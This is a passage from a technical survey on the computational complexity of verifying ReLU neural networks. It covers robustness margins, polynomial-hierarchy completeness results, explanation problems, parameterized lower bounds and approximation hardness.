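So δ* = 2 exactly when φ is satisfiable and ψ is not, and deciding whether δ* has a given value is DP-complete. Raising t always produces an adversarial neighbour in this classifier, so the difficulty comes entirely from finding the largest margin.

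*The Polynomial Hierarchy* proves the corresponding theorem for shortest tours with a similar construction. The construction joins two graphs, one for each formula, into a single instance with n cities. The shortest tour has length n if both formulas are satisfiable, n + 1 if only ψ is, n + 2 if only φ is, and n + 3 if neither is. Testing whether the shortest tour has length exactly n + 2 therefore determines whether φ is satisfiable and ψ is not.

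The exact question is probably harder than both threshold questions. If it were in NP, all of DP would be in NP. Since DP includes coNP, NP would then equal coNP. The same would follow if the exact question were in coNP.

### Computing the bound with an NP solver

The class FP^NP contains the functions that can be computed in polynomial time with repeated calls to a solver for NP problems, where each call counts as one step and may depend on the answers to earlier calls. Jenner and Torán, in *The Complexity of Obtaining Solutions for Problems in NP and NL*, describe a general method for optimisation problems, which finds the best value by binary search and then constructs, bit by bit, a solution with that value. For real-valued inputs, the method also needs a limit on the number of bits required to write the optimum.

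Each linear program has its maximum at a corner, so the argument that limits the length of counterexamples also applies to the optimum. The optimum is therefore a fraction whose numerator and denominator have at most B bits, where B is polynomial in the size of the instance. The computation has three steps.

1. Ask the solver whether δ* ≥ θ for suitable values of θ, halving the interval each time, until the interval containing δ* is shorter than 2⁻²ᴮ.
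2. Find a certificate for the lower end of this interval. To do so, ask for one bit at a time whether a valid certificate begins with the bits found so far followed by a 1.
3. Solve the linear program that belongs to this certificate.

The maximum of that program is at least the lower end of the interval and at most δ*. Two different fractions with denominators of at most 2ᴮ differ by at least 2⁻²ᴮ, so the maximum is δ*.

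In the example with the margin ReLU(4x − 2) − 1, the search starts from the interval [0, 1]. The solver returns "no" for 0.5, "yes" for 0.25, "yes" for 0.375 and "no" for 0.4375. Only one certificate is then left, in which the ReLU is active for both inputs. Its linear program maximises 4x − 3 subject to 4x′ − 3 ≤ 0 and x ≤ x′ + 0.1. The maximum is 0.4, at x = 0.85.

B is polynomial but can be large for bigger networks. Two copies of a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs need about 600 variables. If the weights are 32-bit fixed-point numbers, the determinant formula gives a B of roughly 25,000, so finding the exact fraction could take tens of thousands of calls. Few users would need more than the six decimals that 24 calls provide.

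### Krentel's theorem and the matching hardness proof

Krentel showed in the 1980s that FP^NP has complete problems. Buhrman and Thierauf report in *The Complexity of Generating and Checking Proofs of Membership* that one of them is finding the lexicographically smallest satisfying assignment of a formula, which is the first in alphabetical order when assignments are written as strings of zeros and ones. Swapping true and false turns this into finding the largest one.

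The proof starts from any computation that makes polynomially many calls to an NP solver. A formula can describe a guessed record of this computation, with the solver's answers as its leading variables, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The formula requires certificates only for "yes" answers, so a satisfying assignment may contain false "no" answers. The largest satisfying assignment contains none, because changing the first false "no" to "yes", adding the missing certificate and continuing the computation correctly from there would give a larger satisfying assignment. All its answers are therefore correct. *Functions Computable with Nonadaptive Queries to NP* (Buhrman, Kadin and Thierauf, 1994) outlines the corresponding argument for the smallest assignment.

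A margin can encode this problem. Let φ be a formula with n variables, and let vᵢ = 2·ReLU(xᵢ − ½) be the value that the network q gives to variable i. It is 1 at xᵢ = 1 and 0 for xᵢ ≤ ½. Define

R(x) = 2ⁿ⁻¹·v₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²·v₂ + … + vₙ,

F(x) = min(R(x) + 1, 2ⁿ·q(x)).

If x is a satisfying assignment, R(x) is the number whose binary digits are the entries of x, and F(x) = R(x) + 1 because q(x) = 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, F(x) = 0 whenever q(x) = 0. If q(x) is positive, rounding x gives a satisfying assignment, and rounding never lowers R because it raises every positive vᵢ to 1. No input can therefore give F a larger value than the largest satisfying assignment does.

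Now let the margin be

1 + F(x) − (2ⁿ + 1)·Ψ(t/ε).

As in the reduction from SAT-UNSAT, raising t from 0 to ε always makes the margin zero or negative, so δ* is 1 plus the maximum of F. If φ is unsatisfiable, δ* = 1. Otherwise, δ* − 2 written in binary is the largest satisfying assignment. The new weights have about n bits, so the network stays small. Computing δ* is therefore FP^NP-complete.

For example, take the eight clauses on three variables and remove a ∨ b ∨ c and ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c. Only 000 and 110 (a and b true, c false) satisfy the remaining six clauses. The larger assignment is binary for 6, so δ* = 8.

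Jenner and Torán present a theorem by Krentel that if logarithmically many calls were enough for every function in FP^NP, then P would equal NP. So unless P = NP, no method can compute δ* exactly with only logarithmically many calls. Binary search does need only logarithmically many calls when the answer is short, meaning that the optimisation problem has only polynomially many possible values. One example is the size of the largest clique (set of mutually connected vertices) in a graph, which is a whole number between 1 and the number of vertices.

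Finding some vulnerable input may also be easier than finding the most confident one. Jenner and Torán report a result by Watanabe and Toda that, unless NP = coNP, a single call to a solver that returns an arbitrary satisfying assignment is not enough in general to find the largest one. Similarly, an attack that finds one pair of inputs gives a lower bound on δ* but does not show how far below δ* that bound is.

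### How far up the hierarchy this goes

The questions about δ* correspond closely to questions about shortest tours, which *The Polynomial Hierarchy* arranges in order of increasing difficulty:

| Question about δ* | Complexity | Corresponding question about tours |
|---|---|---|
| Is it at least θ? | NP-complete | Is there a tour of length at most k? |
| Is it at most θ? | coNP-complete | Do all tours have length at least k? |
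| Is it exactly θ? | DP-complete | Does the shortest tour have length k? |
| What is its value? | FP^NP-complete | How long is the shortest tour? |
| Which pair of inputs attains it? | FP^NP-hard, and computable with an NP solver | Which tour is shortest? |

A polynomial-time algorithm for the problem in any row would imply P = NP, and would therefore give one for every other row. The differences between the rows matter only when complexity is measured more finely, by how many calls to an NP solver a problem needs and how those calls may depend on one another.

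Any yes/no question that can be answered in polynomial time once δ* is known, such as whether the third decimal of δ* is a 7, is easier than Σ₂P-complete problems unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. These questions are in P^NP, the class of yes/no problems corresponding to the function class FP^NP. Every problem in P^NP is also in Σ₂P, because a Σ₂P algorithm can guess the NP solver's answers together with certificates for the "yes" answers (∃), and then check that no certificate exists for any call answered "no" (∀).

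P^NP is also closed under negation, since the computer can reverse its final answer. If a question in P^NP were Σ₂P-complete, then Σ₂P would equal P^NP. Σ₂P would then be closed under negation and so equal Π₂P, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Few complexity theorists expect this, although no one has ruled it out.

### The same increase for a single input

The increase from coNP to FP^NP comes from computing an optimum, and it also occurs for local robustness. For a fixed reference input x₀, the smallest tolerance for which the network is locally robust is the largest change in the output within distance ε of x₀. Binary search with an NP solver finds this number in the same way as δ*, except that each certificate contains one activation pattern instead of two.

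The hardness proofs become simpler in the local case because they no longer need the input t. As in the proof that local robustness is coNP-hard, let x₀ be the centre of the cube and let ε = ½. The network

max(q_φ(x), 2·q_ψ(y))

outputs 0 at the centre. The largest change is 1 exactly when φ is satisfiable and ψ is not, so deciding whether it has a given value is DP-complete. The network F also outputs 0 at the centre, and its largest change is 1 plus the number that the largest satisfying assignment spells in binary. Computing the largest change near one input is therefore FP^NP-complete.

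Both networks have their minimum at the centre, so the global version of the question, which lets both inputs vary, again has the same answer and the same complexity class as the local one.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen similarly compare the step from checking a given δ to finding the minimal bound with the step from verifying a ball of given size to finding the largest robust ball around an input. The definition of the largest ball also has the form "there exists a radius such that for all inputs …", and monotonicity again removes the alternation, because a network robust within some radius is robust within every smaller one. In the example, the input 0.85 keeps its label for every radius below 0.1 and can lose it at exactly 0.1, so there is no largest robust radius either.

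Local optimisation is also slow in practice. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis computed the exact Lipschitz constant over an L∞ ball of size 0.1 for a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, trained to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. Each computation took 69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation about as large as the mean. Replacing the yes/no variable of each ReLU with a continuous one reduced the time to about 0.2 seconds, but the resulting upper bound was on average 39% too high.

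## Questions that need real quantifier alternation

The definition of the minimal globally robust bound begins with "there exists a δ", but this quantifier can be removed because the largest allowed δ works whenever any δ does. Other ∃∀ questions also drop to coNP if some candidate, known in advance, works whenever any candidate does, because it is then enough to check that one. Such a candidate exists when the quantified variable is a single number and the property depends monotonically on it. There is usually no such candidate when the variable is a set of weights or input features, because there are exponentially many combinations and rarely one that is at least as good as all the others. For ∀∃ questions, the corresponding condition is that a single response works for every input. Adversarial perturbations don't meet this condition because they usually depend on the input.

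A proof that the problem is complete for Σ₂P or Π₂P shows that the alternation is real, because it rules out every reformulation in NP or coNP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Failing the test is not enough to show this.

### Choosing weights that make a network robust

Robust training looks for weights (∃) such that no allowed perturbation changes the label (∀). In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is Σ₂P-complete even if the network has to be robust on only one input x₀. An instance also contains a network f with adjustable parameters θ and a fast test v that determines which parameter values are allowed. The question is whether

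∃θ: v(θ) = 1 and ∀x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ f_θ(x) = f_θ(x₀).

The theorem as printed has "implies" in place of "and", so any forbidden parameter setting would satisfy it. The proof uses "and".

The proof starts from a formula φ(a, b) with two groups of variables, a and b. Deciding whether some assignment to a makes φ false for every b is Σ₂P-complete. The classifier's parameters, which are restricted to 0 or 1, encode a. Its inputs encode b, with values above ½ counting as true. The classifier returns label 0 at the centre of the cube, and everywhere else it returns label 1 exactly when φ is true. With the centre as x₀ and ε = ½, the classifier is robust exactly when its parameters make φ false for every b.

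This classifier must detect the centre exactly, so it uses very steep ramps. Marro and Lombardi assume that inputs have a fixed precision, so no input lands partway up a ramp. The assumption is unnecessary if the classifier uses the network q, which is positive only where the rounded input satisfies the formula. In this version, biases of 0 or 1 supply the values of a, an added input t is 0 at the reference point, and the classifier's scores are ½ and min(q(a, b), Ψ(t/ε)). Raising t can then change the label exactly when some b satisfies φ(a, b), so the theorem also holds for real-valued inputs.

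The restriction on the parameters is essential because, with free weights and no accuracy requirement, setting the last layer's weights to zero makes any network constant and therefore robust. The theorem concerns only the choice among restricted settings, so it doesn't show that every form of robust training is this hard. Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between the attacker's NP problem and the defender's Σ₂P problem helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences, though they acknowledge that their theorems cover only the worst case.

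### The smallest network for a function

Wurm calls a network N minimal if no network with fewer neurons computes the same function. This means that every smaller network M must differ from N on some input, which is a ∀∃ statement. To place the problem in Π₂P, Wurm observes that one can refute minimality by guessing a smaller M and checking that M and N are equivalent, which is a coNP problem.

This argument requires M to have a short description, but Wurm's proof does not limit the length of M's weights. The bound that works for inputs does not apply to these weights, because the unknown weights of different layers are multiplied together, which makes the conditions on them nonlinear. The membership proof is complete if the length of M's weights is limited.

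A related problem avoids this difficulty by asking whether every deletion of a non-empty set of hidden neurons changes the function. The guess is a set of neurons, so the problem is in Π₂P. But a network can pass this check without being minimal. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, and deleting either or both of its hidden neurons changes the function. If neurons without a ReLU are allowed, though, a single output neuron can compute x with no hidden neurons.

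Wurm asked in 2024 whether the two problems are Π₂P-complete, and the question still appears to be open. The corresponding question about Boolean formulas has an answer. In *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas*, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2011) describe formula minimisation as Σ₂P-complete under Turing reductions, which may call the target problem many times. *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions* (2026) extends this to stricter reductions, which convert each instance into a single instance of the target problem. These results do not transfer directly to ReLU networks, because two networks can agree on all inputs of zeros and ones and still differ on inputs in between.

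Two other results from 2026 come closer to answering Wurm's question but do not settle it. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) studies the fewest hidden neurons needed to approximate a given network within a tolerance. In Lee's reduction, this number is 0 if a formula is unsatisfiable and at least d + 2 if it is satisfiable, where d is the number of inputs. This proves NP-hardness, which is a lower bound only at the first level of the polynomial hierarchy.

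Myrisiotis (2026), in *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset*, supplies a list of numbers to use as weights and biases, and asks whether a network built from them can match a target network. Approximating the target on the unit cube to within 1 is Σ₂P-complete, even if the new network has a single neuron and no ReLU. Matching the target exactly on all real inputs is easier when the number of neurons has a fixed limit. A set of test inputs of polynomial size then distinguishes any two candidates that compute different functions. All candidates that match the target on the tests therefore compute the same function, and the question splits into two conditions:

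- some candidate matches the target on the tests (NP);
- no candidate that matches it on the tests differs from it elsewhere (coNP).

The problem is therefore in DP. If the limit on neurons is part of the input, the exact problem lies between DP and Σ₂P. Wurm's problem has no fixed limit either, and its weights are free, so the DP result does not settle its complexity. The result is still a reason not to assume that exact minimisation is complete for the second level.

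### Sufficient reasons, for one input and for all

A sufficient reason for a classifier's decision is a set of input features whose values fix the label, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a classifier returns the majority of three yes/no features. For the input (yes, yes, yes), any two features form a sufficient reason, so there are three smallest sufficient reasons.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares this local notion with a global one, in which the same set of features must be sufficient for every input. In the majority example, only the set of all three features is globally sufficient, because any omitted feature decides the output when the other two disagree.

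Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether a given input has a sufficient reason of at most k features is Σ₂P-complete. Adding features to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, so this property is monotone too. But monotonicity helps only if the candidates are totally ordered, as numbers are. Sets of features are only partially ordered by inclusion, and with n features one input can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n different smallest sufficient reasons.

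The global version is only coNP-complete, because there is just one minimal set. Suppose S and T are both globally sufficient, and let x and y be two inputs that agree on the features that S and T share. Changing x to match y outside S keeps its label the same, because S is sufficient. The changed input agrees with y on all of T, so it also has the same label as y. Therefore x and y have the same label, and the shared features are sufficient on their own.

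A feature belongs to the unique minimal set exactly when changing it alone can change the label of some input. To prove that the set has more than k features, it is enough to list k + 1 of them, each with a pair of inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different labels. An algorithm can find the whole set with n calls to a verifier by trying to remove each feature in turn. No algorithm can solve the local problem with polynomially many calls unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

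Bassan and colleagues classify five tasks, each in a local and a global version. In the table, a perceptron is a single neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The results for decision trees also hold for free binary decision diagrams, a more general model.

| Task | Decision trees: local / global | ReLU networks: local / global | Perceptrons: local / global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P / P | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | P / coNP-complete |
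| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete / P | Σ₂P-complete / coNP-complete | P / coNP-complete |
| Is this feature absent from every minimal sufficient set? | coNP-complete / P | Π₂P-complete / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is this feature in every sufficient set? | P / P | P / coNP-complete | P / P |
| What share of inputs keep their label when these features are fixed? | P / P | #P-complete / #P-complete | #P-complete / #P-complete |

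Global queries are therefore not always harder than local ones. Checking a set of features already involves a "for all", and quantifying over the explained input as well only makes that block longer. The local search is hard because there are many local sets to choose from, and requiring one set to work for every input removes that choice. For perceptrons, however, the global version is harder. When the input is known, the weights determine how much each feature contributes, so choosing the best features is easy. The global version has no fixed input, and Bassan and colleagues prove it hard by a reduction from the subset-sum problem.

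The easier global answer can also be less useful, because a global sufficient reason often includes nearly all the features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) notes this problem and therefore also studies a weaker requirement, that fixing the features preserves the label with at least a given probability. For a single input, fixing one more feature can lower this probability. The average over all inputs cannot fall, because two random inputs that share more features are, on average, at least as likely to have the same label. If the inputs come from a fixed data set, removing features one at a time finds a minimal global set in polynomial time even for neural networks, while the local version is NP-hard. The guarantee then covers only that data set's distribution.

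### When every confident input has an adversarial neighbour

Global robustness with a margin says that no confidently classified input is vulnerable. The opposite extreme is that all of them are:

∀x ∈ D: C(x) ≥ δ ⇒ ∃x′ ∈ D: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and C(x′) ≤ 0.

Here C is again the margin of the chosen class. If this property fails, at least one confident input is locally robust.

A single query on the doubled network cannot decide whether every confident input is vulnerable. It can find a pair (x, x′) in which x is confident and x′ has left the class, but this shows only that one confident input is vulnerable. Take the classifier with margin ReLU(4x − 2) − 1 on [0, 1], with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. The pair (0.8, 0.75) shows that 0.8 is vulnerable. The property is still false, because every neighbour of 0.9 has a margin of at least 0.2. The counterexample is the single input 0.9, and confirming it requires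 checking every point in its neighbourhood.

The property is in Π₂P by Sontag's theorem, which assigns statements about real addition and comparison to levels of the hierarchy by their number of quantifier blocks. Such a statement can express a ReLU network by giving each neuron's value its own variable. Wurm explains that these variables add no alternation, because the inputs determine them and they can join the block of the input they depend on. The property therefore has one ∀ block followed by one ∃ block.

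As with ordinary robustness, if a counterexample x exists, there is one short enough to guess. This is because eliminating the inner quantifier block leaves linear conditions on the outer variables, with coefficients of polynomial length. A local robustness check can confirm the guess. Each further block lengthens the numbers by a polynomial amount, so their length stays polynomial as long as the number of blocks is fixed.

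Sontag's theorem does not cover unknown weights, because they multiply unknown neuron values. Wurm shows that verifying a network without ReLUs is in P when the weights are known, but becomes ∃ℝ-complete when each weight may vary within a small interval. Marro and Lombardi's parameters avoid this problem because the computer can guess them as zeros and ones.

### The alternation cannot be removed

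The property is also Π₂P-hard, as a variation on the network q shows. Start from a formula φ(a, b) and the Π₂P-complete question of whether every assignment to a has some b that makes φ true. Let all inputs lie between 0 and 1, let ε = ¼, and rescale q so that ¼ already counts fully as false and ¾ fully as true. Define

p(a, b) = Σ min(aᵢ, 1 − aᵢ) + Σ |bⱼ − ½|,

C(a, b) = 2 − min(1, p(a, b)) − 2·q(a, b),

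and set δ = 2. An input is confident only if p and q are both 0, so every aᵢ must be 0 or 1 and every bⱼ must be ½. A perturbation of ¼ can then give each bⱼ either truth value but cannot change how any aᵢ rounds.

If some b satisfies φ together with a, moving to that b makes q equal to 1 and the margin at most 0. If no b does, q is 0 throughout the neighbourhood and the margin stays at least 1, so the input (a, ½, …, ½) is confident and has no adversarial neighbour. Every confident input is therefore vulnerable exactly when every a has a b that satisfies φ with it.

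For example, let φ be (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b), which is true when a and b differ. The confident inputs are (0, ½) and (1, ½). Moving them to (0, ¾) and (1, ¼) lowers each margin from 2 to −¼, so the property holds. If the second clause is a ∨ ¬b instead, no b satisfies φ when a = 0, so (0, ½) is a confident input with no adversarial neighbour.

In this proof, the confidence threshold excludes inputs with some aᵢ between the truth values. Wurm encountered such inputs when studying backdoors. If a patch may contain any real numbers, an attacker can set a pixel to ½, which makes a variable and its negation both false. The Σ₂P-completeness proof for backdoors therefore works only for patches with values from a finite list, and the hardness of the real-valued version is open. The proof above also does not settle Wurm's question about the property without a threshold, which requires every input to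 have a neighbour with a different label.

Marro and Lombardi found a related alternation in a defence called Counter-Attack, which searches for an adversarial example within distance ε of each input and flags the input if it finds one. To fool the defence, an attacker must find an input that has the wrong label (∃) and keeps that label throughout its ε-ball (∀). No such input exists within ε of the original, because the original would itself be an adversarial example for it. At larger distances, deciding whether one exists is Σ₂P-complete for inputs of fixed precision. Running the defence requires an NP search, so the attacker has the harder problem in the worst case.

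### Alternation in systems that keep running

HyperLTL is a logic for hyperproperties of systems that run indefinitely. It adds quantifiers over runs to linear temporal logic, which describes how a single run develops over time. Without alternation, self-composition reduces a HyperLTL formula to an ordinary temporal property. With alternation, the standard algorithm complements an automaton at each switch between ∀ and ∃, which can make the automaton exponentially larger. The memory required is logarithmic in the size of the system without alternation, polynomial with one switch, and exponential with two. Each further switch adds another exponential.

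For ReLU networks, each switch between quantifiers raises the problem by only one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and every level is solvable with polynomial memory. Checking HyperLTL is harder in general because a system's runs can be unboundedly long. Like feedforward networks, some of these systems have no cycles, so all their runs end after a bounded number of steps. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner showed in 2018 that for such systems, the complexity of checking HyperLTL also rises through the polynomial hierarchy with the number of alternations.

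## Lower bounds in input dimension, depth and accuracy

coNP-completeness depends only on the total size of an instance, so it cannot register that the global question has twice as many input variables as the local one. Parameterized complexity is a finer measure. It treats one feature of the instance, called the parameter, separately from the total size N. The natural parameter here is the number of inputs d.

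A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time g(d) · Nᶜ, where c is a constant and g can be any function of d. A larger d can increase the factor g(d) but not the exponent of N. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, for example, 2ᵈ · N² is about a billion, while Nᵈ is 10³⁰. W[1]-hard problems are at least as hard, in this sense, as finding d mutually connected vertices in a graph, and most complexity theorists expect none of them to be fixed-parameter tractable.

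Sharper bounds follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾, where o(n) stands for any function that grows more slowly than n. The ETH implies that P ≠ NP and that no algorithm finds d mutually connected vertices in time g(d) · Nᵒ⁽ᵈ⁾.

### Counting linear regions

In a network with one hidden layer of k ReLUs, each ReLU switches between active and zero along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs. The k hyperplanes divide the input space into at most

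1 + k + C(k, 2) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k hyperplanes. Three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, although three ReLUs have eight activation patterns. For a fixed d, the number of regions grows like kᵈ.

Froese and colleagues build on this count with an algorithm that lists all the regions and solves a linear program on each. With h hidden layers of k ReLUs each, every layer can split each existing region again, so the number of regions grows like kʰᵈ.

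A local check on a network with one hidden layer therefore takes about kᵈ linear programs. In a global check, x and x′ can lie in different regions, so the same method needs a linear program for every pair of regions, or about k²ᵈ. A network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in one hidden layer has at most 20 billion regions. At a million linear programs per second, the local check would take about five and a half hours and the global check more than 12 million years. Computing the Lipschitz constant is closer to the local check, because it needs only one slope per region.

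For some values of ε, a global check doesn't need to consider every pair of regions. If ε is so large that any two inputs in the domain count as close, x and x′ can be chosen independently, so two passes through the regions are enough to find the largest and smallest outputs. If ε is so small that the steepest region contains two inputs ε apart in the direction of fastest change, the largest change in output is ε times the Lipschitz constant, which can be computed in one pass.

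With a single input, an algorithm does not need to check the pairs, whatever the value of ε. The k ReLUs divide the line into at most k + 1 intervals. If the ends of the domain count as breakpoints, the largest change occurs either between two breakpoints at most ε apart or between a breakpoint and a point exactly ε away. An algorithm can sort the breakpoints and slide a window of width ε along them, keeping track of the highest and lowest output inside it. This takes about k log k steps instead of k². For several inputs and an intermediate ε, no comparable shortcut is obvious.

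### Why the exponent grows with the number of inputs

The hardness proof from 3SAT gives every variable its own input, so the input dimension d grows with the formula, and the proof leaves open whether networks with few inputs are easy to verify. Froese and colleagues settle this question by reducing from the coloured-graph problem they also use for Lipschitz constants. The problem is to find d mutually connected vertices, one of each of d colours, and their network has one input per colour.

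Every vertex has a whole number as its code, and each colour has an input that selects a vertex by taking the value of its code. The network's output has a narrow spike of height 1 wherever an input equals the code of a vertex of its colour. For every pair of colours, the network also adds the two inputs and has a spike wherever the result equals the sum of the codes of two connected vertices of those colours. The codes come from a set in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the sum identifies both vertices. If the red vertices have the codes 1 and 2 and the blue ones 4 and 8, a sum of 6 can only come from the vertices with codes 2 and 4.

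There are T = d + d(d − 1)/2 such tests. The output reaches T if the graph contains the required vertices, and otherwise it is at most T − 1.

The construction also applies to robustness. The network's output is 0 at the origin and never negative. Let the domain be a cube centred on the origin that contains all the codes, let ε be half its side length, and let δ = T − ½. The network is locally robust at the origin exactly when the required vertices don't exist. It is globally robust under the same condition, since no two outputs can differ by more than the largest output. Both questions are therefore W[1]-hard in d, even with one hidden layer and one output. Under the ETH, neither has an algorithm running in time g(d) · Nᵒ⁽ᵈ⁾. Froese and colleagues prove the same bound for computing the Lipschitz constant.

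These bounds don't separate the local question from the global one, because the exponents in kᵈ and k²ᵈ are both proportional to d and the notation o(d) ignores constant factors. The coloured graphs also can't be used to prove that kᵈ steps are necessary. The network has three ReLUs for every vertex and every edge, so the graph has fewer than k edges. When d is even, d mutually connected vertices can be paired up into d/2 edges, so trying all combinations of d/2 edges solves these instances in about (√k)ᵈ steps.

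Froese and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can verify networks in time kᶜᵈ for some c below 1. A proof that the global question requires time k²ᵈ would need different instances, in which varying both inputs makes the search harder. It would probably also need a stronger assumption than the ETH, because the ETH doesn't fix the constant in the exponent.

### One hidden layer, many layers, narrow layers

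*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Earlier hardness proofs for one hidden layer used more outputs than inputs, and those for a single output used an unlimited number of layers. Papers often call a network with one hidden layer "two-layer" because they count the output layer.

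Their proof uses a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights wᵢⱼ. The network computes

φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

with two ReLUs for each absolute value. If all inputs are 0 or 1, the output is the total weight of the edges between the zeros and the ones. For a triangle with w₁₂ = 2, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −3, the input (1, 0, 0) gives 2 − 1 = 1. The paper proves that φ is positive somewhere exactly when some division of the vertices into two groups has a positive total, and that deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete.

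Scaling the input of φ by any positive factor scales its output by the same factor. So if φ is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin, and shrinking the input region doesn't make the problem easier. Consider a classifier with the scores φ(x) and 0 that resolves ties in favour of the second class. For every ε > 0, a perturbation of the origin of size at most ε can change the label exactly when a division with a positive total exists. If none exists, the label is constant, so requiring the same label for all pairs of nearby points in a cube around the origin leads to the same decision problem.

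Additional layers make the problem harder in the parameterized sense. Each class in the series W[1], W[2], … contains the one before, and complexity theorists believe that each is strictly larger than the last. Froese and colleagues show that verification with h hidden layers is W[h]-hard in d.

If the number of layers is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with a single input. A single number can encode a list of choices as its digits, and Froese and colleagues use each successive layer to extract one digit. They also spread c choices over about √c inputs with √c digits each, so that about √c layers are enough to extract them all. The exponent hd in the running time of region enumeration is then roughly c. Under the ETH, no algorithm can reduce this exponent to something like h + d, which would be only about 2√c. The doubled network has twice as many inputs and nearly the same depth,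 so its exponent is about 2hd. As with one hidden layer, the lower bound does not determine whether the factor of 2 is necessary.

Verification also remains hard when the network's width is limited. Bournez and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether some input from a given convex region produces an output in another given region. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for feedforward networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer.

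Their main results concern iterated networks, which run repeatedly on their own output, and only some of these results carry over to a single pass. If the number of steps T is written in unary, as a string of T marks, chaining T copies of the network produces an ordinary feedforward network of polynomial size, which gives the theorem for a single pass. The NEXP-completeness for T in binary does not carry over, because the chained network can be exponentially deep, and neither does the undecidability for unlimited T.

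The narrow network simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each half of the tape becomes a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The tape content 01, for example, becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Numbers that begin with 1 are at most 1/2, and numbers that begin with 3 are at least 5/6. A continuous function can separate them because of this gap, which binary notation would not leave.

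As in the networks built from formulas, most points in the input region don't encode anything. Bournez and colleagues rule these points out as solutions with the fourth neuron, which becomes positive and stays positive once the simulation reads a digit other than 1 or 3. Running two copies of a narrow network side by side doubles its width from four to eight, plus a few neurons for the perturbation, so a fixed limit on width doesn't separate the local question from the global one.

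### Approximate answers

Jordan and Dimakis, in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the output can change, is hard to approximate, even roughly. Under the ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates it for L1 or L∞ distance within a factor of S¹⁻ᶜ, for any constant c > 0, where S is the size of the network's description. The proof is a reduction from the problem of finding the largest set of vertices with no edges between them in a graph, which is also very hard to approximate.

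Froese and colleagues later removed the limit on the factor by showing that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard with two hidden layers, for every Lp distance, including L1, L2 and L∞. The problem is also W[1]-hard in the input dimension d, so having few inputs does not make it fixed-parameter tractable. The proof adds a second hidden layer with a single ReLU, so that the new network outputs zero everywhere unless the original network has a positive output somewhere. The Lipschitz constant is then either zero or positive, and an estimate within any factor would distinguish the two cases. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2025) rules out polynomial-time constant-factor approximation of a network's maximum.

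The largest output change of the network q is 0 if the formula it encodes is unsatisfiable and 1 if the formula is satisfiable. This holds both locally, at the centre of the cube with ε = ½, and globally on the cube. An algorithm that estimates this change within a factor F must return 0 for an unsatisfiable formula and at least 1/F for a satisfiable one, so it would decide satisfiability however large F is. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the largest output change within any factor, locally or globally.

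Allowing a fixed additive error doesn't make the problem easier. Multiplying q by 1,000 makes the largest change either 0 or 1,000, so an estimate that is off by at most 400 would also decide satisfiability.

This argument needs at least two hidden layers, because Froese, Grillo and Skutella show that a polynomial-time algorithm can test whether a network with one hidden layer is zero everywhere. The algorithm merges the ReLUs that switch along the same hyperplane, then computes the slope in any region. If that slope is zero, checking one neighbouring region is enough, because the slope changes across every hyperplane where a ReLU switches. The network φ still gives a weaker result for one hidden layer. Its largest increase from the origin is zero or positive depending on whether a suitable division of the graph exists, so estimating that increase within any factor is NP-hard. The largest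 change in either direction can be positive in both cases, because φ may also fall below zero.

### Networks that compute convex functions

The difference between kᵈ and k²ᵈ disappears for some restricted networks. An input-convex network has no negative weights after its first layer, so it computes a convex function. With one hidden layer, the function has, up to a constant, the form

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x + b₁) + … + ReLU(aₖ·x + bₖ).

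The slope in a region is the sum of the vectors aᵢ of the active ReLUs. *Parameterized Complexity of Lp-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of the sum of any subset of these vectors.

For L∞ distance, the size of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. One can try all 2ᵈ ways of assigning signs to the coordinates and, for each, add up exactly those vectors whose entries, with those signs, have a positive sum. For the vectors (3, −1), (−1, 2) and (2, 2), two plus signs give sums of 2, 1 and 4, so all three are included. They add up to (4, 3), which has size 7. The other sign choices give at most 4, so the Lipschitz constant is 7. Froese and colleagues extend this method to input-convex networks of any depth, with a running time of 2ᵈ times a polynomial.

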